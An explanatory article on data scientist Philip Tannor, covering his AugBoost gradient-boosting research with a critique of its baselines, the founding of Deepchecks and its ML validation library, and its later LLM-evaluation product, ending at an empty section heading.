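# Philip Tannor: career and work on testing machine learning systems

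## Education, military research and the AugBoost algorithm, to 2019

Philip Tannor is an Israeli data scientist. In 2019, Tannor and Shir Chorev founded Deepchecks, a company that built software for testing machine learning systems, and Tannor led it as chief executive. In May 2026, the Israeli security company Check Point agreed to buy its team and intellectual property. Before founding Deepchecks, Tannor earned a physics degree, did machine learning research in the Israeli military, and published an algorithm called AugBoost.

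A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from example data instead of rules written by a programmer. To build a detector for phishing websites, a developer might collect sites already labelled as genuine or fraudulent and describe each one by a row of numbers, its features. An algorithm then adjusts the model until its answers fit the labels. A model can fit these examples, the training data, almost perfectly and still fail on new websites, so the developer holds back other examples, the test data, and measures performance on those. Validation is the wider job of checking, before and after release, that a model and its data are fit for use. A detector that passed its tests may be useless months later, for example, because phishing sites have changed.

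Large language models (LLMs), which matter to Tannor's later career, are machine learning models that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to text. AugBoost belongs to an older and still very common kind of machine learning that works on tables of numbers.

### Talpiot, two degrees and a research group

According to the company's own profile, Deepchecks' *Philip Tannor*, Tannor graduated from the Talpiot programme in the class of 2012 and has an M.Sc. in electrical engineering from Tel Aviv University, with a thesis in machine learning. Tannor also earned a B.Sc. in physics from the Hebrew University as part of Talpiot, according to a webinar announcement, Data Phoenix's *GPT on a Leash*.

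Talpiot is a selective Israeli military programme that combines a science degree with technical service. Participants study physics, mathematics, computer science or a combination of these. According to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Nurturing Future Generations*, the programme began in 1979 and admits 50 students a year based on leadership and ability in mathematics and science. They train for three years and commit to six more in the armed forces or the ministry. According to Globes' *Study*, two Hebrew University professors, Felix Dotan and Shaul Yatziv, designed the programme after the 1973 Yom Kippur War exposed a gap between military research and field operations.

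It is unclear from the profile whether "class of 2012" refers to the year the course started or ended. The end fits better, because six years of service from 2012 would have finished around 2018, just before Tannor founded Deepchecks, while nine years from a start in 2012 would have run to 2021.

A study by Omer Doron, a Talpiot graduate, and Ilya Strebulaev of Stanford University found that about a quarter of the programme's graduates had become entrepreneurs, according to Globes. It is hard to tell how much of that comes from the training, since the programme picks unusually able teenagers.

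Only an outline of Tannor's military work is public. Jewish Business News' *Deepchecks open source solution for ML validation raises 14 million seed* (2023) describes Tannor and Chorev as friends from the Israeli military, where they worked on machine learning. Data Phoenix credits Tannor with leading a "top-tier" research group on problems in language, computer vision and signal processing, but does not name the employer. Together, the accounts suggest a military group. Neither gives a unit, a rank, the group's size or anything it built, so outsiders cannot check the "top-tier" description. The DeveloperWeek Management (2024) speaker list mentions Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, and the Prime Minister's Office in Chorev's biography, which is not evidence of where Tannor served.

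The master's thesis is much better documented. According to Data Phoenix, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence accepted the work in 2019, and the conference published it as *AugBoost* (2019), by Tannor and Lior Rokach. Rokach, a professor at Ben-Gurion University, joined the faculty in 2005 after earning three degrees from Tel Aviv University, according to the university's *Prof. Lior Rokach*. In 2009, he and Alon Schclar had published a way of building many models from random projections of the same data, and AugBoost draws on that research. Tannor and Rokach later worked together on Deepchecks. Rokach is a co-author of Chorev, Tannor and colleagues (2022), *Deepchecks*, the paper on the company's testing library, and a company directory, Startupim's *Deepchecks*, lists him as chief scientist.

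### How AugBoost works

AugBoost modifies gradient boosting, a method that adds small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about single features that ends in a number. Write Xᵢ for the features of example i, yᵢ for its correct answer, L for the loss (a measure of error) and Mₜ for the whole collection of trees after round t. Ordinary gradient boosting then runs as follows:

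1. Start with M₀, the single constant that gives the lowest total loss on the training data.
2. In round t, work out for each example which way the current output should move to reduce the loss: rᵢ = −∂L(yᵢ, M(Xᵢ)) / ∂M(Xᵢ), at M = Mₜ₋₁.
3. Train a new tree, Dₜ, to predict rᵢ from Xᵢ.
4. Find the weight ρₜ that minimises the total loss of Mₜ₋₁ + ρₜDₜ, and add the weighted tree to the collection.

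With the loss ½(y − M)², the target in step 2 is the remaining error, y − M. If the correct answer is 1 and the trees so far produce 0.3, the next tree's target is 0.7.

In ordinary gradient boosting, the targets change in every round while the features stay the same. Tannor and Rokach's algorithm, AugBoost, changes the features too. Before step 3, it computes new features from the original ones and builds the tree using both. Without this step, AugBoost is the same as ordinary gradient boosting.

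Two earlier methods were similar to AugBoost. In 2011 Pierluigi Casale and colleagues used random projections between boosting rounds, a method that Tannor and Rokach call RPBoost. In 2018 Hugh Chen and colleagues trained a neural network once, before boosting began, and gave its features to the trees. The main version of AugBoost combines the two ideas by training new neural networks between rounds on the error that remains at that point.

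The paper argues that this should be safe because boosting gives each tree a different target, which makes features that depend on the target less risky. In a random forest, another method that combines many trees, every tree has the same target. Features that already encode that target could make the trees so similar that the forest is little better than a single tree.

AugBoost comes in three versions, which differ in how they make the new features:

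- **AugBoost-ANN** trains an artificial neural network to predict the current errors, discards its output layer, and uses the values in the last hidden layer as features. The network has three hidden layers, each as wide as its input. Training stops once the loss on a random 15% of the training data has failed to improve for ten passes.
- **AugBoost-PCA** uses principal component analysis, which re-expresses the data along new axes, ordered by how much the data vary along each. It ignores the correct answers. The benefit comes from a weakness of trees: a question about one feature can only cut the data parallel to an axis, and a cut along a rotated axis is a diagonal cut in the original data.
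- **AugBoost-RP** uses random projection, which mixes the features with random weights. It ignores the answers as well.

One of the paper's datasets, for example, is for phishing detection and describes 1,353 websites in three classes by nine features. AugBoost splits the nine features at random into three groups of three and turns each group into three new features, which it adds to the original nine to make 18. It keeps this set for ten rounds, because a single small tree can use only a few of the features, and then draws new groups to build another. Over 150 rounds, it uses 15 sets.

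For classification, the whole procedure runs once per class. By the paper's description, the phishing model would therefore contain 450 trees, and the neural version would also train 135 small networks (15 rebuilds × three groups × three classes). Tannor and Rokach acknowledge that the neural version is slow and therefore hard to tune. Rebuilding less often saves time, but they expect long gaps between rebuilds to leave the trees too similar to one another.

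### The test on 20 datasets

Tannor and Rokach compared five methods: the three versions of AugBoost, RPBoost, and LightGBM, a widely used implementation of gradient boosting. The 20 classification datasets ranged from 270 to 43,500 examples and from two to ten classes. They ran every method with default settings and used 10-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine.

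The score was cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct class, averaged over the test examples. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is zero. An uninformative model, which gives each of K classes the same probability, scores ln K.

On a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), the five methods' average ranks across the datasets were 2.25 for AugBoost-ANN, 2.5 for AugBoost-PCA, 2.65 for AugBoost-RP, 3.7 for LightGBM and 3.9 for RPBoost. A Friedman test showed that rank differences this large would be unlikely by chance alone (p < 0.01). In pairwise follow-up tests, AugBoost-ANN ranked ahead of LightGBM at p < 0.05, and AugBoost-PCA did so at p < 0.1. The paper reports no significant advantage over LightGBM for AugBoost-RP.

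That is more modest than the abstract, which says that all the variants "outperformed GBDT and previous related work" on the 20 tasks (GBDT is gradient boosting with decision trees). According to the results section, all three variants beat LightGBM on 11 of the 20, but the published table shows 13. The paper's two similar counts against RPBoost match the table, so the 11 is probably a mistake that understates the method's performance. LightGBM has the lowest loss of all five methods on five datasets.

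The paper's statistics also have problems that can be checked from the printed ranks. The paper gives the Friedman result as an F value of 17.88, but that is the chi-square form of the statistic. The F form is about 5.5, and the result is significant either way. AugBoost-PCA's average rank is better than LightGBM's by 1.20, slightly less than the gap of about 1.23 that the standard tables for the follow-up test require for p < 0.1 with five methods and 20 datasets.

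### A weak baseline

LightGBM's scores are a bigger problem. The paper includes no comparison with random guessing, but the score expected from guessing can be calculated from the number of classes alone.

| Dataset | Classes | Loss from even guessing (ln K) | LightGBM | Best AugBoost version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shuttle | 7 | 1.95 | 6.35 | 0.0007 |
| nursery | 5 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 0.071 |
| car evaluation | 4 | 1.39 | 1.62 | 1.31 |
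| contraceptive method | 3 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| messidor | 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

LightGBM did worse than uninformed guessing on three datasets and barely better on two more. Its loss was 6.35 on a task that a similar algorithm solved almost perfectly, so it was not working properly there. On "shuttle" and "nursery", its loss also varied between folds by nearly as much as its average, so it probably failed on some folds and worked on others.

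Default settings are a plausible cause. LightGBM's default trees can have up to 31 leaves, against at most eight for those in scikit-learn, the library whose code AugBoost extends. Large trees easily overfit small datasets, and most of these datasets are small. Of the five with more than 5,000 examples, LightGBM won on three ("adult", "pen digits" and "frogs") and broke down on the other two ("shuttle" and "nursery"). In practice, a data scientist would use smaller trees or stop adding trees once the loss on held-back data began to rise. Using each method's defaults treats the methods equally in one sense, but the results then reflect the defaults as much as the methods.

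That explanation does not fit "Car evaluation", where AugBoost also did badly. Ruan and Li (2020), in *Adaptive Generation Model*, used a dataset of the same name and size, with classes of 1,209, 384, 69 and 65 cases. A model that ignored the features and always predicted those proportions as probabilities would score about 0.84, but all five methods in the AugBoost paper scored between 1.31 and 1.62. The task is not hard, since Ruan and Li classified 98.55% of their test cases correctly with XGBoost, another standard boosting library. The scores in the AugBoost paper also hardly varied between folds. Something systematic seems to have gone wrong, perhaps in preparing the data or scoring the predictions.

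Tannor and Rokach also tested scikit-learn's gradient boosting but left it out of the table because it did so poorly. They report that it lost to LightGBM on 18 of the 20 datasets. LightGBM did worse than guessing on three datasets, so scikit-learn's version must have done worse than guessing on at least one of those three.

AugBoost-ANN's lead over LightGBM is no longer statistically significant when "shuttle", "nursery" and "car evaluation" are excluded. The gap in average rank falls from 1.45 to about 1.2, and with 17 datasets even p < 0.1 requires a gap of about 1.33. This rough check favours LightGBM, since it removes three of that method's worst results and leaves a smaller sample. Still, a claim to beat LightGBM should not depend on three datasets on which LightGBM was malfunctioning.

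The comparison with RPBoost is more reliable, because Tannor and Rokach ran it with their own code and changed only a few settings. AugBoost-RP beat RPBoost on 18 of 20 datasets. Both methods use random projections, so the gain must come from the other changes, which were keeping the original features, splitting them into groups, and reusing each new set for ten rounds. Tannor and Rokach name all three as likely contributors, but they changed them together, so the experiment cannot show which of them matters. The three versions of AugBoost hardly differed in rank, which weakens the case for the neural version. It is the most original part of the paper and takes by far the most computation, but it ranked only slightly ahead of a random mixing of columns.

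### Later uses of the method

Goharfar, Babaki and colleagues (2022) ran the closest thing to an independent trial, reported in *Indoor Positioning via Gradient Boosting Enhanced with Feature Augmentation using Deep Learning*. They placed ten Bluetooth beacons in a parking area of 12.5 by 18 metres, moved a small computer around it for 1,090 seconds, and trained models to work out its position from the signal strengths. On one split of the data, AugBoost-ANN had a smaller average error than XGBoost at every number of rounds they tried. Its best average error was 0.64 metres, against 0.72 for AugBoost-RP. The neural features helped here, which is plausible for noisy radio data.

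However, that result came from one site and one split. Over eight splits, Goharfar and colleagues report an average error of 0.77 metres for AugBoost-ANN and compare it with 3.99 metres for XGBoost. The XGBoost figure comes from another team's paper, which had 1,401 possible locations rather than 54, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about which algorithm is better.

Ruan and Li borrowed only the PCA step, for a different design that stacks layers of models. Adding it raised accuracy on six of seven datasets, and the average gain over all seven was 0.7 percentage points. Some gains were tiny, such as about one test case on "car evaluation". Ruan and Li also kept half as many features after the rotation, whereas Tannor and Rokach had found in preliminary experiments that reducing the number of features did not help.

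Other researchers have combined boosting with learned features without using decision trees, though their work does not test AugBoost. GrowNet, the method in *Gradient Boosting Neural Networks* (2020), boosts small neural networks and passes each one's internal features to the next, alongside the original data. *Random Feature Representation Boosting* (2025) continues this line of research.

AugBoost remained research code. Ecosyste.ms' *AugBoost* lists an anonymised copy whose README says the module for predicting quantities "has an issue and doesn't work yet", so only classification runs. That copy was last changed in January 2021 and had 16 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Tannor and Rokach had suggested building the method into LightGBM, XGBoost or a third library, CatBoost, and explained that they chose scikit-learn because its code was simple to modify. A LightGBM version would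 also have allowed a cleaner experiment, because the two methods compared would have had the same trees and defaults and differed only in the new features.

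## Founding Deepchecks and building its open-source testing library, 2019 to 2022

Shir Chorev had much the same training as Tannor. According to AI Council's *Shir Chorev*, a conference biography, Chorev also went through Talpiot, studied physics at the Hebrew University and earned an M.Sc. in electrical engineering from Tel Aviv University. Chorev started Talpiot in 2009 and moved into cyber research at Unit 8200 in 2012, according to The Org's *Shir Chorev*, a career directory entry. If Tannor's "class of 2012" is a graduation year, the two friends from the military were probably in the same intake. Chorev led machine learning research at the Prime Minister's Office from 2017 to 2019, then became Deepchecks' chief technology officer.

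Forbes Israel put both founders on its 30 Under 30 list in 2021, according to *Philip Tannor and Shir Chorev on Forbes Israel’s 30Under30 List (Hebrew)* by Grove Ventures, an early investor. Grove says they had raised $4.3 million in a first round that it led with another Israeli fund, Hetz Ventures.

### From monitoring to testing

Tannor (2022) recalls in *900 Stars in 2 Weeks* that before Deepchecks built its testing library, it spent about a year and a half working mostly on monitoring, which means watching models already in use and warning when something goes wrong. Heads of AI at large companies complained about this problem more than any other, and they would pay for a solution. But selling to them was slow because, before anyone could try the product, a supporter inside the customer's company had to secure a budget and get approval from the IT and security departments.

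In January 2021, the algorithm team started a side project. Users would upload a model and its data to a website and get back a PDF report on both. Four or five data scientists liked the idea, but they asked whether they could add their own checks, whether they had to send their data to Deepchecks' servers, and whether they could have a Python package instead. The company decided that it could not build both this and the monitoring product at the same time, so it shelved the side project.

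In September 2021, the team found a way to use the same tests in an open-source Python package and in the monitoring system. Data scientists would test models with the package before release, and the monitoring system would run the same tests afterwards. A three-day company hackathon in October produced a working demo, and Deepchecks then moved more than 80% of its resources to the package. Deepchecks released it on 6 January 2022, the date the team had set about three months earlier.

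SiliconANGLE's *Deepchecks raises $14M to validate machine learning models continuously* (2023) reports instead that the founders first intended to build a traditional machine learning operations (MLOps) platform (software for building, deploying and running models) but soon saw a larger opportunity in validation. This is the reporter's summary, and the article does not quote either founder on the change.

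Chorev gave another account after the release, in a podcast interview with Liran Haimovitch titled *Deepchecks's Shir Chorev*. She said the founders had encountered unstable models in their own projects and found no established way to test them. Later, while analysing faults in customers' live models, they realised that they could have caught many of these faults during research or just before release.

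The two founders' accounts are consistent, though Tannor emphasises the commercial reasons and Chorev the technical ones. In 2021 Grove Ventures described a product that alerted engineers to possible errors in real time, which also supports their accounts. The company therefore probably started with monitoring. SiliconANGLE's version may be a loose summary, since monitoring is one part of MLOps, or it may describe a plan the founders dropped early.

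### Why models are hard to test

Programmers can measure how much of their code their tests run, and thorough tests reach every branch. Chorev told Haimovitch that machine learning has no good equivalent. The possible inputs to a model are practically endless, and exercising every number inside a neural network would not show that its answers are right.

Models also fail without raising an error. If a feature ranged from 0 to 1 in the training data but arrives on a scale from 0 to 100 after release, the model still returns a prediction. The correct answers that would expose the mistake may not be available for months. A lender, for example, finds out which loans it should have refused only after borrowers stop paying.

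Chorev had nearly released a broken model this way. After cutting about 50 features down to two, Chorev rechecked the model just before deployment and found that its predictions were no better than random. Switching software frameworks had shuffled the examples but not their labels, so the model had been trained on randomly assigned labels. Finding the cause took about a day.

Teams usually dealt with such risks by having their most senior member review a model with its developer and ask what the developer had checked. Chorev argued for automating this review because much of it is the same for every model. What counts as a problem varies by field, but duplicate data or a leak from the test data can affect almost anyone.

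### Checks, conditions and suites

The library turns that review into code. In their 2022 paper, Chorev and colleagues describe three building blocks:

- A **check** inspects one aspect of the data or the model. It produces a chart or table for a person to read and a value that other code can use.
- A **condition** applies a rule to that value and returns pass, fail or warning, with a short explanation.
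- A **suite** runs an ordered collection of checks, with any conditions attached, and puts the results in one report.

At the time of the paper, the library had more than 39 checks, in five groups, for models that work on tabular data. Checks for images were still in beta.

| Group | What the checks inspect | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Differences between the training and test data | Drift in each feature; drift in the correct answers |
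| Integrity | Faults in the data | Duplicate rows; a few pieces of text in a column of numbers |
| Methodology | Mistakes in building the model | Test rows that also appear in the training data; too many rounds of gradient boosting |
| Evaluation | The model's performance | Comparison with a simple model; groups of cases with unusually high error |
| Overview | Basic information | The type of each column; the model's settings |

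The library has ready-made suites for three stages of a project. When new data arrive, it checks for faults such as duplicates, outliers and inconsistent labels. After the developer splits the data, the library compares the training and test sets and checks for data leakage, which is information in the training data that reveals the answer but won't be available in real use. One method scores how well each feature predicts the answer on its own, since a feature that does so almost perfectly may be a leak. After training, the library measures the model's performance and looks for types of cases where it does badly.

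One of the most useful checks is to compare a model with a very simple one. Chorev told Haimovitch that a drop in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.85 may be normal, but that a naive model beating the real one is a clear sign of a fault. Such a comparison could have exposed the malfunctioning LightGBM models in the AugBoost paper.

### A duplicates check

Suppose the duplicates check finds that 700 of a table's 10,000 rows are copies, and the developer has added a condition that fails above 5%. The check returns 7%, so the condition fails and the report shows that figure as the reason.

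The copies might come from a broken data pipeline that loads some records twice. Those records would then have too much weight in training, and if copies of one row landed in both the training and test data, the model could score well by memorizing it. But the developer might also have copied rows on purpose. In fraud detection, where legitimate cases far outnumber fraudulent ones, developers sometimes repeat the fraudulent examples to give them more weight in training. Chorev and colleagues acknowledge that duplicates from this kind of oversampling can be valid.

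The result is 7% in both cases, so the developer has to know where the rows came from. Even deliberate copying is harmless only if it happens after the data is split into training and test sets. The library has a separate check for test rows that also appear in the training data, which would catch copying done before the split.

### A drift check

For features with categories, the 2022 version measured data drift with the Population Stability Index (PSI). If qⱼ is the share of category j in the training data and pⱼ is its share in the new data, then

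PSI = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ).

The index is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they differ more. For example, 50% of a shop's customers might pay by card, 30% by cash and 20% by bank transfer in the training data, and these shares might later become 30%, 30% and 40%.

| Category | Training share (q) | New share (p) | (p − q) × ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.102 |
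| Cash | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Transfer | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.139 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | 1.00 | **0.241** |

Whether 0.24 is a problem depends on which threshold the developer uses. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a paper on credit scoring, gives a rule of thumb that treats scores from 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a collection of data-quality measures for medical AI, treats anything above 0.2 as significant. Neither rule accounts for sample size, though chance moves the score more in small samples. Some statisticians therefore prefer thresholds from a statistical test, according to *A critical review*.

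New categories cause another problem. In the example in Deepchecks' *Train Test Feature Drift*, the training data contain apples, oranges and bananas, and lemons make up 10% of the altered test data. The share of lemons in training is zero, so the formula divides by zero and the index is infinite. The library still gives a score of 0.22 and fails the feature against a limit of 0.2, so it must have replaced the zero with a small positive share. The score depends heavily on this share, which the user may never see. A share of 1% gives about 0.23, which is close to the published score given that the data are randomly generated, but 0.1% would give about 0.48.

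Deepchecks later changed its default from PSI to Cramér's V. Its *Drift User Guide* recommends Cramér's V because it runs from 0 to 1, while PSI has no upper limit and is hard to explain. The payment example coincidentally also scores 0.24 on Cramér's V if the two datasets are the same size.

The new default can miss changes in rare classes. For example, it doesn't detect the share of fraudulent transactions doubling from 0.2% to 0.4%, which could matter a great deal to a bank. The guide suggests an option that gives every class equal weight regardless of size, but users have to know about the problem to turn it on.

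### Faults that the checks can miss

A dataset can change without failing any single-feature drift check. For example, half of a company's customers might be young and half old, with half living in cities and half in the countryside. If the young customers live in cities in the training data but in the countryside in the new data, the shares in each column stay the same, so each column's drift score is zero.

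The library can also detect differences between datasets that don't show up in any single column. It trains a gradient boosting model to tell the old rows from the new ones, and if the model can do so easily, the datasets differ. This check cannot detect a change in how the features relate to the correct answers when the features themselves look the same. Deepchecks gives the example of a job market in which experience becomes more important than a degree, so education no longer predicts income as well. Detecting that change directly requires correct answers for the new data, which often arrive late.

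Chorev and colleagues answer that users can customise every check and suite, add their own, and share suites with others. Customisation solves the problem of thresholds, since a bank and a hospital can set different limits, but it helps less with unknown faults. Somebody has to think of a fault before writing a check for it, so a clean report means only that the model passed the tests someone chose to run.

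The 2022 paper also includes no experiment measuring how many real faults the library catches or how often it raises false alarms. In November 2022, Tobias Macey interviewed both founders for the Podcast.__init__ episode *Build Better Machine Learning Models With Confidence By Adding Validation With Deepchecks*. Macey's list of questions includes one about when Deepchecks is the wrong choice, but the episode page does not give the founders' answers.

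### How widely people used it

The release went much better than the team expected. According to Tannor, the package had about 100 GitHub stars from an earlier quiet release, and reached about 350 on the first day and about 900 within two weeks. Downloads had only just passed 3,000 after more than three weeks. Tannor inferred that many people starred the package and told friends about it before trying it.

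Later download figures are far larger. SiliconANGLE reported more than 500,000 in June 2023 and named Amazon Web Services, Booking.com and Wix as users, but did not say what they used the library for. *Deepchecks Announces Groundbreaking LLM Evaluation Solution for Advanced AI System Validation*, an undated company announcement in CDO Magazine from after that funding round, gives more than 900,000 downloads and over 3,000 stars. By about September 2025, the software index Ecosyste.ms listed 3,889 stars and around 37,900 downloads a month.

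These numbers show that people were interested in the library, but they do not measure how many used it. Tannor warned in 2022 that downloads are hard to measure, because one download might serve thousands of people in a large organisation, while bots and mirror sites add downloads with no user behind them. Automated testing systems may also reinstall the same package on every run.

Adoption by other software is better evidence that developers found the library useful. ZenML, a tool for building machine learning pipelines, offers Deepchecks for testing the data and models in those pipelines. Ecosyste.ms lists seven packages and 92 code repositories that depend on the library, though its counts may include duplicates.

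Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE in 2023 that tools for testing, validating and monitoring models were already widely available. He thought Deepchecks' automated tests before deployment could still appeal to some users.

### Research use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers continued to cite the 2022 paper, for example in *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (2025). The most substantial later use of the library is in *DeepFix*, which Seydou and Sharma presented in March 2026. Their tool runs Deepchecks first, then passes the results to LLM-based agents. Three agents separately analyse the dataset's statistics, the Deepchecks results and the saved model. Another combines their findings, looks for likely causes, ranks the problems by severity and suggests fixes.

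DeepFix can use up to 80 checks, about twice the number given in the 2022 paper. Of these, 44 are for tables, 19 for text and 17 for images, so DeepFix does not run all of them on any single dataset.

Seydou and Sharma built the tool because they found Deepchecks' reports hard to understand without data science training, and because the reports list faults but not how to fix them. They tried it on a consulting project that used photographs to measure food waste. The distribution of labels in the test data differed sharply from that in the training data, with a Cramér's V of 0.92 against a limit of 0.15, and 75% of the test labels did not appear in the training data. The images also differed in brightness, contrast and colour between the two sets.

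DeepFix concluded that the test set was useless for measuring performance, and recommended splitting the data again and adopting a standard procedure for taking the photographs. Deepchecks produced the figures behind these conclusions, and the agents supplied the explanation and advice. This is a good example of the library catching a serious mistake, but it comes from one project at an unnamed company. Seydou and Sharma were still planning a large study to compare DeepFix with other methods, so it is unclear how much the agents add beyond what a competent data scientist could learn from the original report.

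*Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data* (2026) assesses data from GlueX, a particle physics experiment at Jefferson Lab in the United States, and compares existing validation software, including Deepchecks, with a framework for judging whether data are ready for AI. It describes Deepchecks as widely used but finds that even general-purpose tools cover only part of the framework's requirements. The rest need custom development, which supports the 2022 paper's emphasis on customisation but also shows how much work this can leave to users.

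Two of Deepchecks' three ready-made stages come before training. They test the data and would not find, for instance, a layer that the developer defined but forgot to connect. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) is therefore only partly right to group Deepchecks with tools that work after training, in contrast to a new library that tests neural network code before it.

Gwardys also ran the kind of experiment that the Deepchecks paper lacks, inserting bugs into working models and counting how many the new library found. It detected 78% of the bugs in 191 models from families not used to develop it. But of 28 real PyTorch bugs from the programming site Stack Overflow, only three were of a kind that such a tool could detect. So a long list of checks, or even a high score on inserted bugs, doesn't prove that a tool will catch most real ones.

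### Maintenance

People can still download the library, but development has almost stopped. The last release, version 0.19.1, came out on 15 December 2024, according to the security company Snyk. In May 2026, the month of the agreement with Check Point, it was still the current version on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages.

The slowdown began well before that deal. Ecosyste.ms counted only 13 code changes in the year to about mid-2025, out of 1,488 over the project's life. By mid-November 2026, the code had not changed for 320 days and 257 issues were open, according to GitHub data in the software directory Enterprise DNA. Issues typically waited 111 days for a first reply. Anyone who adopts the library now will probably have to fix problems themselves, particularly as the Python packages it relies on change.

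## LLM evaluation, the sale to Check Point and Tannor's present role, 2023 to 2026

The testing library was free, so Deepchecks needed something else to sell. On 15 June 2023 it released a paid version of its platform, with extra security and collaboration features, and announced a $14 million seed round. Alpha Wave Ventures led the round, according to SiliconANGLE, and earlier investors Hetz Ventures and Grove Ventures took part.

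Jewish Business News quoted Tannor at the time as saying that only half of machine learning models reach production, and that those that do often run late, go over budget or fail "in spectacular ways". Tannor gave no source for the figure. Even if it is right, it does not show that poor testing is the cause, since companies also drop models because the data are bad or the predictions turn out not to be useful. Tannor made a stronger argument to SiliconANGLE, saying that software teams would never release a program without testing it systematically, but that companies released machine learning models that way all the time.

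### The move to LLM-based applications

Deepchecks released a package for testing language models in June 2023. Chorev wrote in the Product Hunt launch thread *Deepchecks Monitoring* that many of the people who called about the package wanted help with LLM-based applications. These are products built around an LLM, such as a shop's customer service assistant, with their own instructions, data and limits. The company built a prototype, showed it to several businesses, and launched a product called LLM Evaluation later in 2023.

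Tannor explained the demand in the launch announcement in CDO Magazine. He said companies could build rough prototypes very quickly on services such as OpenAI's, but took much longer than they expected to turn them into finished products, largely because of problems with quality, consistency and company policies.

Data Phoenix's announcement of Tannor's *GPT on a Leash* webinar, held on 12 December of either 2023 or 2024, gives two reasons why LLM applications are hard to test. One is that there isn't "one correct answer". A tester can check a phishing detector's output against a label, but when a customer asks whether worn shoes can be returned, dozens of differently worded replies could be right, and a word-for-word comparison with a stored answer would reject most of them.

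The other reason is that each application has its own constraints, such as topics it should not discuss. If a bank forbids its assistant to recommend shares, for example, even a well-informed recommendation would be a failure, although it would be fine in an investment research tool. A general LLM benchmark would not detect this problem.

Both points are sound, though the first has exceptions. Experts can write down the answers to many questions in advance, and Deepchecks itself recommended "golden sets" of curated examples. Its product can also check whether an output contains the same main points as a reference answer.

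In these statements, Tannor discusses the risks of ordinary products: false claims, bias, toxic language, leaks of personal data and breaches of company policy. He takes no position there on catastrophic risks from AI or on how governments should regulate it.

### How the product scored an answer

The most detailed account of the method is a May 2026 paper, *Deepchecks: Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, by Gerner, Madvil, Barak and colleagues (2026). Tannor, Chorev and Rokach are among its 14 authors. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an application first looks up documents and then has an LLM answer from them. Such an application can fail in two places, because the search may find the wrong documents or the LLM may misuse the right ones. Deepchecks therefore gives separate scores for several properties:

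- **Retrieval relevance:** whether the documents help to answer the question.
- **Grounding:** whether the documents support what the answer claims.
- **Completeness:** whether the answer covers every part of the question.
- **Safety:** whether the exchange contains problems such as toxic language, personal data or a jailbreak attempt, in which a user tries to make the LLM ignore its limits.

An answer that fails any of these gets a negative verdict. To get a positive verdict, it needs a high score on all of them, and anything in between counts as unknown. Customers can change the thresholds and add their own properties. For example, a bank could add one for share recommendations.

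Suppose a company's documents allow refunds within 30 days, and its assistant replies, "You have 30 days to ask for a refund, and the money arrives within two days." To calculate the reply's grounding score, the software first uses a small language model to pick out the two factual claims. It then finds the passages most relevant to each claim, and another small model checks whether they support it. The passages support the 30-day refund period but not the two-day payment. The software averages the results into one score.

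Gerner and colleagues do not give the formula for this average. If it is a simple average, an answer with nine supported claims and one invented claim would score 0.9 and could pass even if the invented claim was the one the customer cared about.

### Testing the judge

Many competing tools skip these steps and ask a general-purpose LLM to grade the output, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. Tannor wrote an undated company article about it. According to the summary in Plushcap's *Using LMMs to Evaluate an LLM’s Performance*, the article describes the method as efficient, easy to scale and often in agreement with human graders, but lists bias, transparency and long conversations as unsolved problems.

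The obvious objection is that an automatic judge also makes mistakes, so it needs testing too. Suppose an application gives 100 answers, of which 20 are bad, and the judge flags 24:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Good answers | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| **Total** | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The judge finds 80% of the bad answers (its recall), and 67% of the answers it flags are bad (its precision). *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* suggests these two measures for such tests. Accuracy alone is less informative here, because this judge classifies 88 of the 100 answers correctly, while one that passed every answer would still get 80 right.

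A judge like this would save a reviewer a lot of time, since reading the 24 flagged answers instead of all 100 would turn up 16 of the 20 bad ones. It is less useful for measuring progress. If the developers halve the share of bad answers to 10%, the judge will flag eight bad answers and nine good ones, so the share of flagged answers will fall only from 24% to 17% and most of the flags will be wrong.

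A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct for this. If f is the share of answers flagged, the judge catches 80% of bad answers and it wrongly flags 10% of good ones, then the true share of bad answers is

b = (f − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10).

This gives 20% and 10% for the two cases above. But the team can learn the error rates only by having people label some answers, and the rates may change when the application changes.

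Hugging Face's *Open-Source AI Cookbook* suggests that about 30 human-labelled examples are enough to get a good idea of a judge's performance. That seems too few when failures are rare. If 20% of answers are bad, 30 examples will include about six bad ones, and one more miss will lower the measured recall by 17 percentage points.

Deepchecks accepts much of the objection. Gerner and colleagues write that LLM judges can be subjective, expensive and inconsistent between prompts, and can favour documents that appear early in a list. Deepchecks' home page, *Evaluate AI Progress with Know Your Agent*, says that tools centred on LLM judges do not meet the needs of production systems. The company had a commercial reason to say this, since it was selling a larger platform. The same page also advertises creating LLM judges "within minutes".

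Asked in a Product Hunt thread about the future of automated testing for LLM-based applications, Tannor imagined software running suites of tests, some of which might need to check that people had annotated some of the outputs. Tannor did not specify in the comment how many outputs people should label or how accurate a judge should be.

The company's profile of Tannor also credits him with an article titled "Human Feedback vs. Synthetic Feedback in LLM Precision". Synthetic feedback means grades from other models. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes human feedback as a costly gold standard and synthetic feedback as a cheaper alternative that can bias the results.

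### How accurate the scores were

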